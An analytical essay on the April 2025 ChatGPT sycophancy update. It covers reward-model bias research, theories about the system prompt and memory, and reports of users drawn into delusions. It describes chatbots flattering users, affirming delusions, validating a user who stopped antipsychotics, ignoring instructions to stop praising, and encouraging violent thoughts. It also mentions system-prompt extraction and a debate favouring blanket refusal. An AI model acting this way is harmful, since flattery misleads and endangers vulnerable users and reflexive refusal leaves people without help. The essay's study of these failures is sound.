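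To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

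This is a serious bias, but on most prompts the reward still favoured correcting the user. That is hard to square with the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that sycophancy is structural to preference training and that no amount of data can remove it. The claim starts from a real difficulty, since someone comparing two answers gives a single verdict on many qualities at once and can easily mistake agreement for quality. But this does not mean agreement must win. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three collections of human preferences were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The "fundamental weakness" daemonologist described is real, but its severity depends on the question and on how a company collects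 its ratings.

One of those conditions always applies to thumbs-up feedback: the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this makes rewards more sycophantic because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested much the same in a remark that Lambert quoted. He said sycophancy probably results from having one person do both, especially if that person is the user. If Schulman is right, andyferris blamed a more likely cause than hexaga did, because ratings from independent, paid raters would do less harm than ratings from users.

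Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction that keeps the human ratings. It subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, and the penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the invented example, the penalty would be 0.08. Such agreement is hard to detect because people often imply their beliefs rather than state them, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The correction also applies only to false beliefs, so it might not catch a model that called a bad business idea genius, where no single fact is wrong.

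roywiggins offered a simpler theory, that OpenAI made its model agreeable because it could not easily make it correct. If a user wrongly corrects the model and it gives in, the mistake looks like the user's. If the user is right and the model insists, the mistake is plainly OpenAI's. Agreement therefore makes a model look a little smarter than it is. tbrake recalled what the other kind of failure looked like in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot argued with people instead of admitting that it was wrong. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it deliberately traded correctness for agreement in April. But the mathematics of Shapira and colleagues does connect the two, because training has almost no agreement to amplify in a model that hardly ever goes along with a given mistake. Better knowledge would reduce this kind of sycophancy, which is roywiggins's point seen from the other side.

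### The line about the user's vibe

For a few days, many people thought ChatGPT's system prompt had caused the sycophancy. At the time of the update, the prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", along with one to adapt to the user's tone and preference during a conversation. The replacement prompt included instructions to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison got both versions from a user known as elder_plinius, who specializes in making chatbots reveal their instructions.

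The theory had support from inside OpenAI. When McLaughlin announced the change, he said the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. In the main thread, Willison called the old instruction "the root of this whole issue", and myfonj thought the fix probably did little more than replace that line. TZubiri was wary of a repair that dealt with only the visible part of the problem. On April 30, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the theory but decided to believe it "in the absence of a denial".

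Willison later updated his comparison of the two prompts to say that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause and the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Other observers had reported that the line was much older than the April update. In its second explanation, OpenAI said the prompt change had quickly mitigated much of the harm, which is probably why the theory seemed so convincing. But an instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whatever its cause, so the improvement was weak evidence that the line was responsible.

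Individual users' experiences also suggest that the cause was the model and not the prompt. WhitneyLand told ChatGPT not to compliment its user and to check every answer against that rule. It kept giving compliments and then noted that it had made a mistake. scarface_74, however, had written long standing instructions that asked for an "intellectual sparring partner" and noticed no change when the update came out. These are two anecdotes, but WhitneyLand's is hard to explain if the whole problem was one line of text.

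### Personal instructions and memory

MichaelAza, one of the few commenters who had liked the update, thought OpenAI had simply made the model better at following instructions about personality. Before the update, a request for dry answers would produce the phrase "let's be dry about this" and then a generic answer, but afterwards the answers actually were dry. MichaelAza reasoned that the default personality was already somewhat sycophantic, so a model that followed that personality more closely would flatter more. glenstein agreed that the sycophancy might be "a kind of excess of fidelity" to cues from the user.

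This theory could partly revive the discarded one about the system prompt. An old line in the prompt cannot by itself explain a new behaviour, but a model that follows instructions more closely might start to act on a line it had only partly followed before. However, WhitneyLand's experience counts against this theory, because a model that followed instructions too closely should have stopped giving compliments when told to.

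It is harder to tell whether memory contributed. ChatGPT had recently become able to draw on a person's earlier conversations, and OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse "in some cases", though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The commenter labrador had noticed heavy praise after the memory features arrived and wondered whether they were responsible, but also whether enjoying the praise had changed the prompts that produced it. A single user cannot separate these explanations, because the stored conversations and the user's habits change together.

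OpenAI would also find it hard to separate these causes. Lambert noted that memory may combine stored facts, personal instructions, searches through old conversations and perhaps recent ratings, so a proper test would need a range of invented users with realistic histories. thethethethe had raised the same difficulty in the main thread when others asked why OpenAI had not tested the update with prompts known to cause trouble. A model may behave well in a new conversation but badly when it can draw on a user's earlier ones. thethethethe also asked what happens "when a bad release poisons memories". The rollback replaced the model, but OpenAI did not say in either of its explanations whether it had done anything about what ChatGPT stored while the flattering version was in use.

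## How dangerous the flattery was, and what should replace it

thethethethe, who worried that a bad release could poison ChatGPT's memories, also gave the most alarming testimony in the main thread. Someone thethethethe knew was in "a rapidly escalating psychotic break" and spent a lot of time talking to ChatGPT. thethethethe had seen the chats, called them grim and wrote that the update had "definitely not been helping". After the rollback, things were "still pretty bad".

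ciguy had watched another person "spiral into what seems like a manic episode" over several weeks. The person wrote on Facebook that ChatGPT had studied their chat history and discovered five or six rare cognitive traits, which only one person in a trillion would combine. ciguy first took the posts for an attempt to become an AI guru, but came to think that the person really believed in these special powers.

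labrador wrote about himself, as a retired man with bipolar disorder who lived alone. He called the flattering ChatGPT "The Muse", after a film. It told him he was a genius whose words the world would one day celebrate, and it kept doing so when he asked it to stop. Eventually he was spending 12 hours a day with it. ChatGPT explained to him that a retired man who gets no praise for his ideas will stay longer if he is praised. That explanation is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. labrador also wrote that it was fun while it lasted.

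These reports are unverified, and two of the three describe someone else's illness. The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, but ciguy described a decline over several weeks. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a similar case. A woman named Small was already relying on ChatGPT for her writing in early April 2025 and was soon talking to it for more than 10 hours a day. She said she repeatedly asked whether its claims about her past lives were real, and it never retracted them. If these accounts are accurate, much of the danger came from long use of ChatGPT as it normally behaved, so rolling back one update could not remove it.

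### The sceptics' case

siffin doubted that ChatGPT made much difference. People who use it to confirm ideas from a mental health episode "have to be pretty sick to begin with", siffin wrote, and will find confirmation anywhere. Someone with schizophrenia may take a stranger for a demon with a coded message, and a moment later see a sign in the halo around a street lamp. siffin also thought it almost impossible to make every language model safe for everyone who is mentally unwell.

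thethethethe replied that mental illness is progressive and that not everyone in psychosis reaches the stage siffin described, especially with help. A "sycophant machine in their pocket" that never tires could push them towards it. There is a further difference between a chatbot and a street lamp, which is that a chatbot can argue with a doctor. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, described a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Even so, they classed his episode as substance-induced.

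voidspark made the argument from scale. ChatGPT was "overwhelmingly more helpful than it is dangerous", and with hundreds of millions of users there would always be an edge case. Both halves can be true without settling the matter. If serious harm reached only one user in 10,000, that would have been 50,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

Other sceptics thought people were overreacting. coro_1 considered chatbots much less addictive than Instagram and said people "can pull away pretty easily", but labrador's account contradicts this. intellectronica thought OpenAI should not have given in to the crowd. That view is reasonable if the update was merely irritating, but it doesn't account for thethethethe's report, because a person in psychosis would struggle to adapt to a new version.

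### The "Seffie" conversation

thethethethe and voidspark argued longest about a single example. A Reddit user had posted ChatGPT's reply to someone who had stopped taking medication and begun a "spiritual awakening journey". voidspark called the example "bullshit" and linked to a conversation from the same Reddit discussion, in which ChatGPT calls the user Seffie. The copy of the main thread on frontpage preserves only the excerpts they quoted.

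Seffie had reported hearing something like the voice of God. ChatGPT called this "a really powerful and important moment" and said that these experiences "can be real and sacred". It noticed that Seffie had stopped taking antipsychotic medication, and gently suggested staying "very grounded and deliberate" because an open mind could become overwhelmed. It didn't suggest seeing a doctor in the passage quoted by the user thethethethe.

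According to thethethethe, Seffie next asked why ChatGPT had not advised discussing the decision with a doctor, and what had recently changed in its programming. When Seffie later described a plan that could have hurt people, ChatGPT told Seffie not to act on it, said "this is not real" and called the condition psychosis. According to voidspark, it repeatedly told Seffie to stop and call 911.

voidspark concluded that ChatGPT had quickly grasped how serious the situation was. thethethethe answered that the question about its programming practically gave it the right answer, and that nobody in a psychotic break would ask it. That is too sweeping, but the question does read like a test. The conversation supports voidspark on one point: flattery had a limit, and ChatGPT stopped validating once Seffie announced a dangerous plan. It also supports thethethethe, because the first message already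 mentioned a divine voice and abandoned medication, and a person who never announced a plan might never have reached that limit.

voidspark also tried telling ChatGPT that the user was always right, to see how far it would go. A short trial of that kind cannot reproduce weeks of conversation. bowsamic tried the medication prompt again and got a reply warning that stopping "can be risky without medical supervision". This was better than Seffie's first answer, but jslpc, who takes medicine for epilepsy, reported that ChatGPT still praised the courage of stopping when the prompt sounded confident.

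### Rolling Stone's report and earlier panics

Early in May, Rolling Stone published Miles Klee's report on people whose conversations with ChatGPT had turned into spiritual delusions. In the excerpt FlowingData (2025) quoted, a teacher described losing her partner of seven years to ChatGPT in four or five weeks. He first used it to organize his schedule, but came to trust it over her. It called him a "spiral starchild" and described everything he said as "beautiful, cosmic, groundbreaking".

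Klee had found the teacher through a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". In the main thread, jumploops had called the update perhaps the biggest near-term harm from AI so far and had apparently linked to the same Reddit post. Nothing in OpenAI's explanations supports the idea that the Reddit thread prompted the rollback, though Slashdot's *After Reddit Thread on 'ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis', OpenAI Rolls Back GPT4o Update* could give that impression. Altman had promised a fix on April 25.

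Hacker News also discussed Klee's report, though the copy on frontpage lacks most usernames. One commenter had seen the same thing before with internet pornography, conspiracy theories spread by email, and EverQuest, an online game that players nicknamed "EverCrack". The commenter compared chatbots to a new model of car that hits a pedestrian, and argued that an emergency room that has treated people hit by other cars will know more about the injuries than the dealership that sold this one. If the new cars are no more dangerous than the old, the commenter added, it makes more sense to get pedestrians to look up from their phones. Another commenter remembered spending days alone with StarCraft and internet chat while parents and newsreaders feared that the internet and the singer Marilyn Manson were creating "devil-worshipping zombies".

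One commenter replied that those worries had not been overblown, and pointed to men who now live in online cults. Others disputed that people who believed they were messiahs would have joined a cult anyway, since a cult is much harder to find than one of the world's most popular apps. One thought that without a chatbot, most of them would have had a few odd beliefs but otherwise lived normal lives.

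The car comparison is useful because it depends on whether chatbots harm more people than earlier technologies did, which nobody in the thread knew. It also leaves out that a chatbot can tell someone their delusion is true, which EverQuest did not do even when it absorbed a player's whole day. One commenter wrote that ChatGPT will "amplify whatever direction you take it in".

### What clinicians and courts have found

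OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users might be affected. It estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is roughly 560,000 people according to City AM's *ChatGPT*. It also estimated that 0.15%, including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

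These figures support voidspark's point that such conversations are rare and thethethethe's point that they involve many people. They don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people who already have psychosis also use chatbots. OpenAI also warned that the figures could include many false alarms. For example, if a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will flag about ten healthy people for every one who is ill.

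Hospital records give a better idea of what chatbots do to people who are already unwell. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas in 18 of these cases, and had set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three. But 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who used AI harmlessly.

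siffin was therefore largely right that the people in danger were already vulnerable, but this doesn't make the chatbot harmless. The high number of first episodes fits thethethethe's argument that the illness can still get worse, and that a chatbot may help it do so. The study probably missed cases, because it could only find those where a clinician had written about AI. It also can't say much about GPT-4o in particular. Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after that model's release in May 2024, but ChatGPT's growing popularity could explain this as well.

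*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers chose only logs that showed delusions and had no comparison group, so the flattery might be nearly as common in ordinary conversations. The logs do show that we can't infer from Seffie's conversation how chatbots generally respond to talk of violence.

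The Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models mathematically how flattery could cause them, even in someone who weighs evidence exactly as probability theory requires. An invented example shows why a person may not need to be ill to spiral. Suppose someone gives a grand idea a 1% chance of being true, and believes that ChatGPT agrees with 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. If they treat each agreement as independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by four, and after five they are 91% sure. If ChatGPT would have agreed with anything, its agreement was no evidence, and the person was misled by trusting it despite doing the arithmetic correctly.

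*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. However, seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that ChatGPT drove people to delusions and suicide, even when they had no earlier mental health problems. The suits also claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

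Allan Brooks's case would count against siffin's argument if his own side's account is accurate. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he had no history of mental illness and had used earlier versions for months without incident. The suit over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother fits the hospital records better because, according to Fortune (2025), it describes him as already unstable when he encountered GPT-4o.

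In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 such suits and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). A federal judge later let a separate suit by Soelberg's estate go ahead, as reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Both rulings were procedural and did not decide what ChatGPT had caused. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

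### A good friend or a polite refusal

In the main thread, firtoz asked what ChatGPT should say to someone who has stopped taking medication. josephg recalled a podcast in which an Anthropic employee, whom another commenter identified as Amanda Askell, said Claude should usually answer like a good friend, one who is supportive but pushes back against bad choices. ashoeafoot pointed out that some friends are enablers and imagined one who respects heroin use as a rebellion against the system.

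Anthropic has since measured how often Claude falls short of a similar ideal, a "brilliant friend" who speaks frankly. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier, itself a Claude model, may have made mistakes, and the figures don't measure ChatGPT's behavior in April 2025. Still, a year after the rollback, at a company that trains its models against flattery, the rate was highest for spirituality, the subject of the conversations that had gone wrong for Seffie and the teacher's partner.

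Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in conversations without pushback. This is a problem for josephg's remedy, because a friend who gives in at the first objection is little use to someone with a fixed delusion. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations in which users pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, though Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from this training.

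avereveard wanted a public chatbot to decline altogether, saying that it was not qualified to discuss the matter. Nobody can know how a stranger will react to pushback, avereveard argued, and a plain statement of the model's limits also teaches people something about it. make3 replied that people "just don't want to use a model that refuses", and that a model could disagree while showing that it understood. Teever asked where the refusals would end. Would a chatbot have to decline questions about a stubbed toe, or about how doctors decide to stop chemotherapy?

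Refusing would also leave some people with nothing, which neither of them mentioned. Anthropic found people who had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. On the other side, avereveard had asked who would be responsible if a chatbot's medical suggestion hurt someone. That question has since reached the courts, in the suit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. getnormality's proposal avoids much of the difficulty. The chatbot would ask what the medication is for and whether the person knows the effects of stopping, suggest talking to a doctor and family, and otherwise decline quickly.

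### Choosing a personality or fixing the version

surume wanted users to decide for themselves how much flattery they got. make3 thought 99% of people would never change the default, so OpenAI would still have to choose a good one. worldsayshi asked whether people could also choose that pi equals four. The joke identifies the main problem, since a person who enjoys being called a genius may well choose the setting that does it. taurath had tried ChatGPT's "encouraging" trait and found that it answered "YES, of COURSE!" even to requests for cold analysis.

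cadamsdotcom, who wanted a model to be as predictable as a hammer, recommended turning memory off and running a fixed version through one's own interface. minimaxir used OpenAI's models only through the programming interface, so as to control the system prompt. qwertox went further and wanted companies to publish their system prompts as part of legally binding terms. These measures would have let programmers notice a change or avoid it. They would do little for the people thethethethe worried about, because a fixed version keeps its faults too, and cadamsdotcom expected models that remember and update themselves to be "wildly more popular".

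### What OpenAI adopted

OpenAI has come closest to josephg's and make3's remedy. In October 2025, it announced that under its Model Spec, models should now avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be related to mental distress, and should support users' relationships with other people. It published a sample reply to someone who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a calming exercise and suggests talking to a friend or doctor.

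Clinicians who compared answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own automated tests, the new version behaved as intended in 92% of hard cases, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. According to CBS News, OpenAI said the August version had already cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. Reducing flattery was evidently not enough to teach the model how to respond to a delusion.

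OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks, wider access to crisis hotlines, and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. With that system, users may not get the model they chose, which is nearly the opposite of what cadamsdotcom asked for. In February 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support.

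thethethethe had doubted that OpenAI could test for harm that depends on a user's history. Clinicians now share the concern: *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion over days or weeks. OpenAI has begun testing its models in simulated long conversations. It has also introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, but OpenAI limits this work to self-harm and harm to others. The person ciguy described, who was growing ever more certain of having special powers, would probably not qualify.
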